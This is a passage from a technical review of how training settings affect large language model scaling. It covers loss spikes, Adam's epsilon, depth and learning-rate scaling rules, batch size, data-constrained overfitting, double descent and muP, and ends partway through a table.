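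Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, give a theoretical reason for warmup. They assume an upper limit on curvature that rises linearly with how far the loss is above its minimum, so larger steps become safe as the loss falls. From this they prove that a schedule resembling warmup converges faster than a fixed learning rate. Warmup also seems to matter more as models grow. In the 2023 sweep, the larger models were unstable at a learning rate of 0.3 unless they had a long warmup.

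Adam can cause spikes in a second way, because its running average v responds slowly. Suppose a weight's gradients have been tiny and suddenly become large and steady. If v keeps 99.9% of its old value at each step, it lags far behind m, and within about a dozen steps the weight's updates are 6.6 times their normal size. If v keeps only 95%, the updates are never more than 10% larger than normal. This fits reports that a faster-changing v removes loss spikes. Most of the language models in this section use 95%.

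The cause of the spikes in the largest runs is less clear. A spike can be a version of the catapult effect, in which the weights bounce out of a steep valley in the loss and settle in a flatter one. In a two-weight example from *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), the loss rises tenfold within two steps and then recovers. The paper lists as an open problem whether spikes in large runs work this way.

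Unusual training data can trigger a spike but does not seem to be enough on its own. When Chen and colleagues skipped the batches that set off fast spikes, new spikes soon followed. PaLM's developers had earlier replayed such batches from different checkpoints (saved copies of the model) without reproducing the spikes.

### Gradients smaller than ε

Adam divides by √v + ε, where ε is typically 10⁻⁸. For a steady gradient g, the update is proportional to g/(g + ε). If g is a thousand times larger than ε, the constant has almost no effect. If they are equal, the update is half its normal size. If g is a tenth of ε, the update is about 9% of its normal size, and the layer barely learns even when the learning rate is set to a normal value.

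Wortsman and colleagues found that gradients shrank as models grew and as learning rates rose. In their largest models at the highest learning rates, the typical gradient approached 10⁻⁸. They think this happens because the final normalization layer divides the gradient by the size of the layer's input, which tends to grow at high learning rates. In a model with 4.8 billion parameters trained at a learning rate of 0.3, lowering the optimizer's ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made training diverge.

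Everett and colleagues later found that this matters less for standard parameterization at well-chosen rates. Under SP, gradients in the hidden layers shrink only as 1/√n, so a 16-fold increase in width makes them 4 times smaller. Everett and colleagues started from an ε of 10⁻⁹ and compared three remedies:

- a constant ε of 10⁻¹⁵
- a separate ε for each layer that shrinks in step with its gradients
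- a version of Adam, called Adam-atan2, that replaces the division with an arctangent and needs no ε

None of the three remedies changed the loss under SP or μP in models of up to 26.8 billion parameters, though all of them helped considerably under the mean-field parameterization, where gradients in the hidden layers shrink as n^−1.5. The large benefit in the earlier experiment was therefore probably due to its extreme learning rate. Everett and colleagues still recommend a smaller ε for models with more than a billion parameters, because gradients continue to shrink as models get wider.

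The problem may come sooner in other designs. *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) studies models that send each token to a few specialized subnetworks. Larger models were beyond the study's budget, so it raised ε to imitate the effect of smaller gradients. With one ε for all layers, the hidden activations and the component that assigns tokens to subnetworks both changed less during training.

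### Marin's 32-billion-parameter run

The best public record of a large unstable run comes from Marin. In 2025, the team scaled up the recipe from its 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model had 64 layers instead of 32 and a width of 5,120 instead of 4,096. Its peak learning rate was 7 × 10⁻⁴, lower than the smaller model's 10⁻³ to 1.7 × 10⁻³. Neither model used QK-norm. The larger run included z-loss from the start, so output-logit drift probably didn't cause the instability.

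Marin's retrospective reports many more loss spikes than at 8 billion parameters or in trials at 70 billion. At first the loss recovered quickly each time, and outside advisers disagreed about whether the spikes mattered. The team tried several interventions:

- After about 56,000 steps, they lowered the cap on the gradient's overall size from 1.0 to 0.2, close to its usual value.
- After about 72,000 steps, they began to shrink any update more than two standard deviations above the recent average. They accidentally switched this off for several thousand steps.
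- They also skipped steps with unusually large updates.

These measures may have softened the spikes but did not stop them. Near step 80,000, the loss spiked and settled at a higher level than before. The team rebuilt the optimizer's internal averages, which stabilized the gradients for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. They then switched to Muon, which looked promising until the loss began to climb.

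Finally, they took the weights from step 80,000, added QK-norm, and raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped because the attention layers had to adapt, then returned to its earlier trend. The recovery took about 10 billion tokens according to the retrospective, or 6.5 billion according to Marin's log from the time. The spikes did not come back in the remaining 3.7 trillion tokens.

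The failed repairs used about 20 billion tokens of training. Together with the recovery, they took up only roughly 0.5% of the run's 6.4 trillion tokens. Most of the burden fell on the one researcher who kept the run going on most days, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). The finished model beat Olmo 2 32B, previously the best fully open model, on 32 of 42 tasks.

The team concluded that the attention layers caused the instability. The main evidence is that QK-norm stopped the spikes after changes to the optimizer had failed. The run does not show that size was the cause, since depth, batch size and data had also changed, and the larger 70-billion-parameter trial was smooth. The team notes in its retrospective that the Llama 3 team trained much larger models, apparently without QK-norm, so better settings might also have prevented the spikes.

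### Do larger models have more spikes?

*K2-Horizon* (2026) allows a better comparison because its developers counted spikes in the same way at every size. A spike began when the loss rose more than five typical fluctuations above its recent median. The learning rate fell roughly as the inverse square root of the parameter count, a rule the team based on sweeps of smaller models. (The largest model activates only 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters for each token, and the rule uses the active count.)

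| Parameters | Peak learning rate | Steps | Spikes kept | Spikes discarded | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 375 billion | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 450,000 | 154 | 222 | 40 |

The discarded spikes are those in stretches of training that engineers later threw away by returning to an earlier checkpoint. The largest model had the most spikes per step, but the 7-billion-parameter model had about five times as many as the 32-billion one. Those two models trained on the same batches in the same order, so the data alone cannot explain the difference. The smaller model's higher learning rate, twice that of the larger, may have contributed, and so may chance, since there was only one run at each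 size.

Holding the learning rate at its peak may prolong the instability. In the 0.9-billion-parameter run, where the rate fell along a cosine curve, 91% of the spikes came in the first 40% of training. The other runs kept the rate constant, and only 43 to 67% of their spikes came that early.

Spikes were hard to predict. In the largest model, a high gradient norm raised the odds of a spike only during the last ten steps before it, when the spike may already have begun. Restarting from a checkpoint did not always prevent another spike. After one spike late in the first phase, the team resumed from about 55 steps earlier, and the loss spiked again at nearly the same place in five of the six attempts that got that far. The run got past that point when the team went back another 3,500 steps.

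### How a spike can affect the final loss

Most spikes seem to do little lasting damage. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and hardly affect performance, from wide ones, which can push benchmark scores close to chance. *K2-V2* (2025) reports returning to an earlier checkpoint only for wide, harmful spikes.

A run can also recover only partly, as Marin's did when its loss settled at a higher level near step 80,000. The team did not continue the unrepaired run to the end, so whether its final loss would have been worse can only be inferred. One plausible mechanism is that a spike leaves some attention heads fixed on single tokens, with gradients too small to restore them. The model would then continue with less working capacity than its size suggests. Marin's records do not show that this happened.

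In small experiments, loss spikes have had varying effects on test loss. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025), a transformer learned to find marked items in artificial sequences. After some spikes, training loss kept falling but test loss stopped improving. After others, test loss dropped sharply in a model that had been overfitting. The paper does not establish why the outcomes differed.

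Chen and colleagues could suppress visible loss spikes by ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss, but the model then learned more slowly. A run with a smooth loss curve can therefore still perform worse than a better-tuned one.

Lost training time alone is unlikely to make a larger model worse than a smaller one. The corrected scaling formula of Besiroglu and colleagues predicts that, when both train on 48 billion tokens, a model with 2.1 billion parameters will have a loss about 0.08 lower than a model with 1 billion. Losing 1% of its tokens to spikes would raise the larger model's loss by only about 0.001, and it would have to lose more than half of them to do as badly as the smaller model. An instability that makes the larger model worse must therefore do lasting damage to its weights or force engineers to use much poorer settings.

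## What else must be adjusted as models get deeper and train for longer?

Engineers who widen a model usually also add layers and train it on more data, and both changes shift the best settings. The layers' contributions add up, so each has to be smaller in a deeper network. The best learning rate is lower in a longer run, unless the batch size also grows. Warmup and batch size also have to suit the model, and using the same values for all model sizes can distort the scaling curve.

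### When extra layers raised the training error

The best-known case of a larger network doing worse concerns depth. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained convolutional networks with 18 and 34 layers to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. In a plain network, each layer simply passes its output to the next. A residual network also has connections that skip over layers. The error rates on held-out photographs were:

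| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The 34-layer plain network did worse than the 18-layer one. Its error on the training images was also higher throughout training, so overfitting was not the cause. Kaiming He and colleagues call this the degradation problem. It was more severe on the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, where a plain 110-layer network ended with an error above 60%.

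By the containment argument, the 34-layer network could have matched the 18-layer one if its 16 extra layers had passed their input through unchanged, but SGD did not find a solution that good. Vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause, because the networks normalized their activations after every convolution and their gradients had healthy magnitudes. Training three times as long did not help.

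A plain layer can pass its input through unchanged only if it learns weights that reproduce the input despite the nonlinear function. Residual connections, which transformers also use, make this easy by adding the input back to the output of the layers they skip (the residual branch), so weights of zero are enough. With these connections, which added no parameters, the 34-layer network was almost three percentage points more accurate than the 18-layer one. Accuracy kept improving up to 152 layers.

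Both depths started at a learning rate of 0.1 and followed the same rule for lowering it, so the comparison did not retune the learning rate for depth. A small later experiment suggests that retuning would have solved only part of the problem. In *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019), a simplified plain network with 44 layers would train only at a learning rate ten times lower than the other networks used. Even at that rate, the plain network's training loss rose from 0.13 at 32 layers to 0.46 at 44, while the residual version's rose from 0.055 to 0.083. However, every network trained for the same number of passes, so the deepest plain network's higher loss may partly reflect slower training at the lower rate.

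He and colleagues found that a learning rate of 0.1 was slightly too high at the start of training for a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, so they used 0.01 for about the first 400 steps. They also trained a 1,202-layer network, which reached a training error below 0.1% but had a test error of 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for the 110-layer network. They attribute the higher test error to overfitting.

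### How residual branches add up

A transformer's final activations are the sum of its input and the output of every residual branch, so the argument about random and aligned sums applies to depth as well as width. At initialization, the outputs of L branches are roughly independent, so their sum grows like √L. After a training step, the changes in those outputs tend to point the same way, so their sum grows like L. Going from 2 to 128 layers makes the first sum 8 times larger and the second 64 times larger. A final normalization layer removes the overall growth, but the changes are still 8 times larger relative to the activations.

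Changes can also grow as they pass through later layers. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (Wong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on this growth. If each layer can enlarge a change by up to 10%, 128 layers can multiply it by up to about 200,000. Dividing every branch's output by the number of layers lowers that bound to about 1.1.

Depth scaling rules multiply each branch by L^−α and Adam's learning rate for the hidden layers by L^(α−1), with α between ½ and 1. *Tensor Programs VI* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses α = ½. With 64 branches, each multiplier is then 1/8, and the initial outputs add up to √64 × 1/8 = 1. The weight updates also shrink to 1/8 of their former size, so the changes add up to 64 × 1/8 × 1/8 = 1.

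In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose α = 1 and named the result CompleteP. When depth increases from 2 layers to 128, CompleteP multiplies each branch by 1/64 and keeps the hidden learning rate the same. Gradients inside the branches also shrink, so CompleteP divides Adam's ε by 64.

The two groups disagree about what a deep network should preserve. A transformer branch contains at least two weight matrices in a row, and when both change, the product W₂W₁ changes by

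ΔW₂·W₁ + W₂·ΔW₁ + ΔW₂·ΔW₁

At α = ½ the updates shrink like 1/√L, so between 2 and 128 layers the last term becomes 8 times smaller relative to the other two. As depth grows, each branch behaves more like a linear function of its weights, and settings tuned on a shallow model may not suit a deep one. At α = 1 the last term stays the same size relative to the others. Yang and colleagues object that any α above ½ makes neighboring layers compute nearly the same thing. But their proof that ½ is best covers only branches with a single weight matrix, and they found that the best settings for transformers shifted with depth.

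Dey and colleagues tested the rules on transformers with 2 to 128 layers, all trained on 300 million tokens. Width was constant, so SP and μP were the same recipe. When they reused the best learning rate from the 2-layer model, loss improved consistently with depth only under CompleteP. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, in two shapes and on 20 tokens per parameter, again with settings tuned at two layers:

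| Shape | μP | α = ½ | CompleteP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
| 179 layers, width 832 | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |

CompleteP saved the equivalent of 12% of μP's compute for the first shape and 34% for the second. The very deep model trailed the shallower one by 0.084 under μP but by only 0.044 under CompleteP, so about half of the apparent disadvantage of extreme depth came from the scaling rule.

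The evidence for α = 1 is weaker than the evidence for some depth correction. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) found that the best learning rate stayed stable across depths with both α = ½ and α = 1, and that α = ½ gave a slightly lower loss in their largest model. Their transformers used QK-norm, but removing it did not reproduce the failure that Dey and colleagues had reported. They also noticed that the public CompleteP code applied the same ε to all weights, contrary to the CompleteP paper's advice.

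The October 2026 study by Wong and colleagues compared optimizers under the 1/L rule. They trained GPT-2 models of width 256 with 2 to 128 layers on 315 million tokens each, and tried six learning rates at every depth. With Muon, which rescales each matrix's update to have equal strength in all directions, nearly the same learning rate was best at every depth. With AdamW, the best rate was half as large at the largest depths, and training there was less stable. Neighboring rates in the test were 2 to 2.5 times apart, so AdamW's shift is one step on the grid, and the experiment could have missed a smaller shift with Muon.

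### Longer runs need lower rates

The theory of width assumes a constant number of steps, but larger models usually train on more data. Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, measured what this does to the learning rate in more than 250 runs, with a constant batch of 0.5 million tokens. The best rate fell as runs got longer at every model size, and it also fell in a μP model. For models with at least 760 million parameters they fitted

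η* = 0.00155 · N^−0.23 · D^−0.32

where N is parameters and D is training tokens, both in billions. If both grow tenfold, the best rate falls by a factor of 3.5. The extra parameters contribute a factor of 1.7 and the extra data a factor of 2.1, so more than half of the decline (on a logarithmic scale) comes from training for longer. Anyone who tunes several sizes at a constant number of tokens per parameter and plots the best rate against size alone will mistake this for an effect of size.

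Later fits give similar exponents for data. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, obtained 0.35 with a constant learning rate after warmup and batches of 4 million tokens. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports 0.32 with a different optimizer, from runs of a 208-million-parameter model:

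η* = 24.27 · T^−0.320

where T is the number of tokens. For a run of 10.4 billion tokens this gives a rate of 0.0151, and for one 16 times longer, 166.4 billion tokens, it gives 0.0062. An engineer who kept the short run's rate would train with one 2.4 times too high. The constant 24.27 is specific to that setup, but the ratio can serve for others. To convert a tuned rate, multiply it by (short run's tokens / long run's tokens)^0.32.

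Mlodozeniec and colleagues prefer an exponent of ½, which would lower the learning rate by a factor of 4 in the same example. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) tested both exponents and found ½ too large and ⅓ about right. Model size may explain some of the disagreement, since Bjorck and colleagues measured a steeper decline in small models. In their 50-million-parameter model, the best learning rate fell by a factor of 7 between 25 billion and 400 billion tokens, an exponent of about 0.7.

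A power law may also fail over long extrapolations. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) finds that the best rate falls more slowly than expected in long runs. In a normalized network, an update's effect depends on its size relative to the weights, and AdamW's weight decay takes time to bring the weights to a steady size. At the low rates that suit long runs, training spends more of its time before that point. (On very long runs, constant weight decay can also keep shrinking the weights, and Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, reached the same loss in about 30% fewer steps by reducing it along with the learning rate.)

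This uncertainty affects the best-known case of a supposedly mistuned large model. Bjorck and colleagues estimated from runs of up to 100 billion tokens that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1, trained on a trillion tokens, should have used a learning rate of 1.15 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 3 × 10⁻⁴. They extrapolated to ten times as many tokens and did not test the estimate by training the model at the lower rate.

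Corrections for width and training duration seem to work independently. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) compares two μP models, one twice as wide as the other, at several points up to 100 billion tokens. The best learning rate fell slightly as training got longer, but at each point it was about the same for both widths.

### Batch size

Mlodozeniec and colleagues varied batch size and training length separately and arrived at the rule

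η* ∝ √(B/D)

where B is the batch size and D the number of training tokens. D/B is the number of steps, so the best rate depends only on how many steps the run takes. If the data grows 16-fold and the batch fourfold, the rate halves. If both grow by the same factor, it stays the same, which their experiments confirmed.

The rule follows from treating each Adam step as mostly noise. After k random steps of size η, a weight has typically moved by η√k, so keeping that distance constant requires η to fall like 1/√k. This reasoning does not hold for very large batches, where each step contains little noise. Bjorck and colleagues made a more limited check by doubling the batch size in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The best learning rate was higher, but it fell with training length in much the same way.

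Developers often enlarge the batch as they add data, and a study that does so may find that the best learning rate rises with the token budget instead of falling. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) offers a simplified theory in which longer training lowers the best rate at any constant batch size but raises it if the batch grows faster than the ¾ power of the data. A published exponent for scaling the learning rate with data is therefore safe to reuse only if the batch size follows the same rule as in the original study.

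### How neglected settings bent a scaling law

Settings that suit only some sizes can also change the conclusions of a scaling study. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.88, where C is compute, or as C^0.73 after a correction for their large batches. Hoffmann and colleagues found roughly C^0.5. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the first result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and then changed one thing at a time:

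| Setup | Exponent | Growth in best size for 10 times the compute | Best size at Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan-style settings | 0.835 | 6.8 times | 3 trillion |
| Last layer's computation included | 0.706 | 5.1 times | 787 billion |
| Shorter warmup for small models | 0.602 | 4.0 times | 292 billion |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 3.7 times | 183 billion |
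| Optimizer settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 3.1 times | 77 billion |

The first correction, which accounts for 0.129, is to count the compute used for the output logits. Kaplan and colleagues had left this out, and it makes up about 10% of the total in the larger models but 90% in the smallest.

Warmup accounts for another 0.104. Kaplan and colleagues warmed up every model for 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens. A 5-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would stop after 100 million tokens, when its learning rate had reached only 6% of the peak. For a 901-million-parameter model trained at the same ratio, the warmup takes up 9% of the run. At small budgets, the only way to finish the warmup was to train a very small model on far more data than it should have needed. As budgets rose, the best amount of data barely increased, so it appeared that nearly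 all the extra compute should go into model size.

Porian and colleagues fixed this by warming up each model for as many tokens as it has parameters. In the formula fitted in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026), the best warmup length also usually increases with the length of the run. The formula treats each warmup step as setting training back by about half a step but bringing a lasting benefit.

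Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning-rate decay, but matching it to each run changed the exponent by only 0.031. The decay lowered the loss considerably, especially at larger compute budgets, but had little effect on which model size was best.

Tuning the optimizer for each model size mattered more, lowering the exponent by 0.105 from its value with the shorter warmup and no decay. With Kaplan's batch of about 524,000 tokens, the smallest models trained for only a few hundred steps. In sweeps at 20 tokens per parameter, the best batch size grew as N^0.70 and the best learning rate fell as N^−0.36. Small batches also worked better when Adam averaged squared gradients over more steps.

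The shorter warmup and the tuned optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at small budgets, but by very little at large ones. The original settings had therefore hurt small models more than large ones and exaggerated the benefit of size. Lingle's grid had the opposite bias, because a high fixed learning rate ruined the widest model.

The sizes in the table's last column are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, since Chinchilla's budget was more than 20,000 times the largest budget tested. Porian and colleagues also tuned only models of up to 108 million parameters. They tested their fitted rules by using them to set the batch size and learning rate of a 901-million-parameter model, and its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted curve.

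## Can a larger model do worse because data is limited?

A larger model can do worse on new text when training data is scarce and the model trains on it many times. The cause is overfitting, which can happen even in a run that shows no instability. Much of this overfitting can come from weight decay that is too weak for the larger model. In the most thorough study so far, which retuned weight decay at each size, test loss kept falling as model size increased up to 3.2 billion parameters.

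### When repeated data starts to hurt

Muennighoff and Rush (2025) found that training for up to four epochs, or passes through the data, gave almost the same loss as training on fresh data with the same compute. With more repetition, extra compute eventually stopped helping.

To describe what happens after that, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds an overfitting penalty to the scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. For N parameters, U unique tokens and R epochs, the loss is

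L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ · (N/U^γ)^κ

The last term is zero for a single epoch. With more epochs it grows with N, while the size term A/N^α shrinks, so the predicted loss is lowest at

N* = [αA·U^(γκ) / (κP(R − 1)^δ)]^(1/(α+κ))

Increasing model size beyond N* worsens performance when the data and number of epochs stay the same. The larger and smaller models process the same number of tokens, unlike in the equal-compute comparisons of Hoffmann and colleagues. N* falls with more epochs and rises with more data. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports that larger data pools favored more epochs, probably because overfitting began later.

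The fitted N* depends on the training settings. The experiments behind this formula covered models from 15 million to 1 billion parameters, but tested only two weight decays, 0.1 and 1.0, at each size.

### A budget of 200 million tokens

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes on the same 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. They used SP initialization and the AdamW optimizer. They tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs separately for each size, so the number of training steps varied.

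Their standard recipe kept weight decay at 0.1, a common default. Their regularized recipe tuned weight decay as well. For each size, they searched until changing any one setting by one notch (a factor of 2 for epochs and weight decay, about 3 for the learning rate) no longer lowered the loss. Accuracy in this table is the average over three question-answering benchmarks, with a standard error of about 0.7 points:

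| Parameters | Standard: epochs | Standard: accuracy | Regularized: weight decay | Regularized: epochs | Regularized: accuracy | Regularized: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 8 | 54.4% | 0.8 | 16 | 55.1% | about 3.8 |
| 300 million | 8 | 55.3% | 1.6 | 16 | 58.4% | 3.59 |
| 600 million | 4 | 53.4% | 3.2 | 8 | 60.0% | about 3.51 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 | 54.1% | 3.2 | 8 | 60.7% | about 3.47 |

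Under the standard recipe, the lowest loss was about 3.75, at 600 million parameters. The 1.4-billion-parameter model's loss was higher by about 0.02, and the whole tenfold increase in size improved the loss by less than 0.1. Under the regularized recipe, loss fell with every increase in size and closely followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. (The paper shows most losses only in graphs, so the approximate values in the table come from this formula.)

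The difference of 0.02 is small, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model's shape might have caused it, since that model had only 16 layers and the 600-million-parameter one had 24. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 36 layers and a 3.2-billion-parameter model with 48. Large models still overfitted under the standard recipe. Under the regularized recipe, the formula predicted the two new losses to within 0.005 and 0.008, which is about how much the loss varies between runs with different random seeds.

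The best weight decay for the larger models was 32 times the usual value of 0.1. At each step, a weight shrinks by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay, and an epoch took about 800 steps. At the peak learning rates for 1.4 billion parameters, a weight that no gradient renews shrinks over an epoch by 2.4% under the standard recipe and by 92% under the regularized one. If a change to the weights helps with only one document, training reinforces it about once per epoch, so strong decay removes most of it before the document appears again. Changes that help with many documents are reinforced throughout the epoch. This simplified picture suggests why a weight decay of 0.1 did so little to prevent memorization.

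Copying the weight decay from a small model also failed. When the team used 0.8, the best value for 150 million parameters, at every size and retuned only the learning rate and epochs, loss no longer fell steadily as models grew. Copying the best learning rate from a narrow model can produce a similar curve, but there the cause is instability.

The regularized recipe's formula levels off at a loss of 3.43. Averaging the logits of three separately trained 300-million-parameter models gave a lower loss than that. A single 300-million-parameter model, trained on the original data mixed with text generated by an ensemble of eight models of that size, reached 3.36, which is also lower than the regularized recipe is projected to reach at any size. The limit of 3.43 therefore comes from how much the recipe extracts from 200 million tokens, not from a lack of parameters.

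### A second team's results

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, ran similar experiments with 100 million unique tokens. They trained ordinary next-token models and masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens. These are the validation losses:

| Parameters | Next-token, weight decay 0.1 | Next-token, all tuned | Diffusion, weight decay 0.1 | Diffusion, stronger decay |
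|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 3.945 | 3.471 | 3.647 | 3.579 |
| 257 million | 3.880 | 3.422 | 3.603 | 3.484 |
| 664 million | 3.822 | 3.367 | 3.680 | 3.388 |

The diffusion models used the same learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁴, at every size. The largest model had the highest loss with a weight decay of 0.1, but the lowest when weight decay was raised to the values tuned for the next-token models and the other settings were left unchanged. Larger models also began to overfit sooner. At a weight decay of 0.1, the lowest loss came at epoch 789 for the model with 140 million parameters, epoch 483 for 257 million and epoch 141 for 664 million.

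The next-token models with a weight decay of 0.1 also used a fixed learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, with the number of epochs tuned. They improved at every size in the table. This is consistent with the results of Kim and colleagues, whose next-token models did worse only above 600 million parameters. With all settings tuned, loss kept falling and reached 3.340 at 1.4 billion parameters.

Even with good tuning, a larger model helps less when data is scarce. According to the formula Xu and colleagues fitted to their tuned runs, growing from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 0.26 with 100 million tokens and 0.44 with 400 million. The best weight decay depends on model size as well as the amount of data. With 400 million tokens, it was the usual 0.1 for the 72-million-parameter model and 0.8 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

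### Training and test curves

When a larger model has a higher test loss than a smaller one, comparing their training losses shows whether the cause is overfitting or instability. The larger model's training loss is lower if it overfits, and usually higher if training is unstable because its learning rate is too high.

Models of different sizes have to be compared after the same number of epochs. In Kim and colleagues' standard recipe, training loss at first seemed to vary erratically with size, probably because the smaller models had trained for 8 epochs and the larger ones for 4. Their most direct evidence of overfitting is that when every model trained for 4 epochs, training loss fell with each increase in size while validation loss still turned upward.

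Training and test curves also help distinguish overfitting from instability. In a typical case of overfitting, shown in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (Xiao, 2024), an image classifier is trained with repeated passes over CIFAR-10, and its training and test errors fall together at first and then separate. When a run becomes unstable, the training loss itself rises.

Limited data can also make larger models do worse without overfitting. When Xu and colleagues trained for a single epoch on 100 million tokens, validation loss rose from 4.866 at 72 million parameters to 5.303 at 1.4 billion. No text was repeated, so the models could not have gained from memorizing it. At the study's usual batch size, such a run lasts only about 380 steps, and the larger models may have needed more steps or different settings.

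Weight decay complicates these comparisons in several ways:

- Better regularization can make training results worse. Xiao trained an image classifier with and without an L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the weights to the loss. The penalty lowered training accuracy from 85.6% to 80.7% but raised test accuracy from 70.3% to 76.4%.
- An improvement from weight decay does not prove that a model was overfitting. In a 151-million-parameter language model with no gap between training and test loss, weight decay still lowered the test loss from 2.980 to 2.952.
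- Strong weight decay slows progress early in a run. Kim and colleagues found that the strongly regularized model overtook the other only near the end, so a comparison partway through would have favored the wrong one.

### Does retuning always prevent the rise?

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) got a less complete result in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*. They used 100 million unique tokens and chose the most promising combination of model size and epochs for each compute budget. With a fixed learning rate and a weight decay of 0.1, loss fell to a minimum of 3.35 at about 10¹⁹ operations, then rose with more compute.

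The team then fitted rules for the learning rate and weight decay. For a given amount of data, the rules raise weight decay in proportion to N^0.40 and R^0.66, where N is the number of parameters and R the number of epochs. Using these rules lowered the loss and delayed its rise, but did not prevent it. Baron and colleagues suggest that the loss still rose because the rules had to extrapolate too far beyond the model sizes and epoch counts they had tested. Each run also had to use its full compute budget, whereas Kim and colleagues could choose fewer epochs for a larger model. When the team could also use the budget to train an ensemble, loss fell throughout, to below 3.20 at 10²⁰ operations.

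*Practical Scaling Laws* gives a formula in which the best achievable loss rises beyond a critical model size. According to Baron and colleagues, that work kept its hyperparameters fixed across scales, so these results suggest that the critical size may partly reflect weight decay that was too weak for the larger models.

### Double descent

Statisticians long expected test error to be U-shaped in model size, because a small model misses real patterns and a large one also fits noise. But in the 2010s, neural networks with more than enough parameters to fit their training data perfectly kept improving as they grew. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues proposed a curve, now known as double descent, that covers both cases. As Xiao recounts, test error falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, where the model can just fit every training example, and then falls again.

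Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Take n examples with p independent random features and noise of variance 1 in the targets. If training picks the smallest weights that fit best, the noise adds this much to the expected test error:

p/(n − p − 1) for p < n − 1, and n/(p − n − 1) for p > n + 1

With 100 examples, the added error is about 1 for 50 features, 10 for 90 features and 98 for 98 features. Past the threshold, it falls to 11 for 110 features, 1 for 200 and 0.1 for 1,000. Near the threshold, only one set of weights fits the data exactly, and those weights may have to be very large to fit the noise. With many more features than examples, much smaller weights can fit the same data.

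Regularization shrinks the peak by penalizing large weights. When the data barely varies in some direction, its sum of squares s² along that direction is small, and the noise adds a variance of 1/s² to the corresponding weight. An L2 penalty of strength λ changes this variance to s²/(s² + λ)². For s² = 0.01 and λ = 1, it drops from 100 to about 0.01, although the penalty also weakens any real pattern in that direction. Kim and colleagues cite a theoretical prediction for regression that, with the best penalty at each size, the peak disappears and test error falls steadily. Their regularized language models behaved the same way. Their standard recipe showed no second descent up to 3.2 billion parameters, but this was not a clean test because the team chose the number of epochs with the lowest validation loss, so training may have ended well before the models fitted their data exactly.

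Single-pass training of language models rarely comes near the interpolation threshold, because a model that sees each text once has little chance to fit it exactly. In Xiao's single-pass experiments, training and test loss stayed together even as model size grew 500-fold and compute 250,000-fold. But training on repeated data may become more common. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3%, while pretraining compute grows fourfold.

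## Which changes to the training recipe make improvement with size more reliable?

Larger networks improve more reliably when the learning rate of the hidden and output layers is set in inverse proportion to width, while the embedding layer keeps the same rate at every width. The full μP recipe also uses smaller initial output weights and scales attention differently. Later experiments suggest that, for language models trained with Adam, most of the benefit comes from the learning rates. Researchers disagree about why these learning rates help and how much weight decay contributes.

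### The rules of μP for Adam

The table compares μP with SP with a single learning rate. P is the width of the small model that engineers tune, η is the best learning rate they find for it, and n is the width of the model they want to train.

| Part of the network | Initial variance, SP | Initial variance, μP | Learning rate, SP | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 1 | η | η |
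| Hidden layers | 1/n | 1/n | η | ηP/n |
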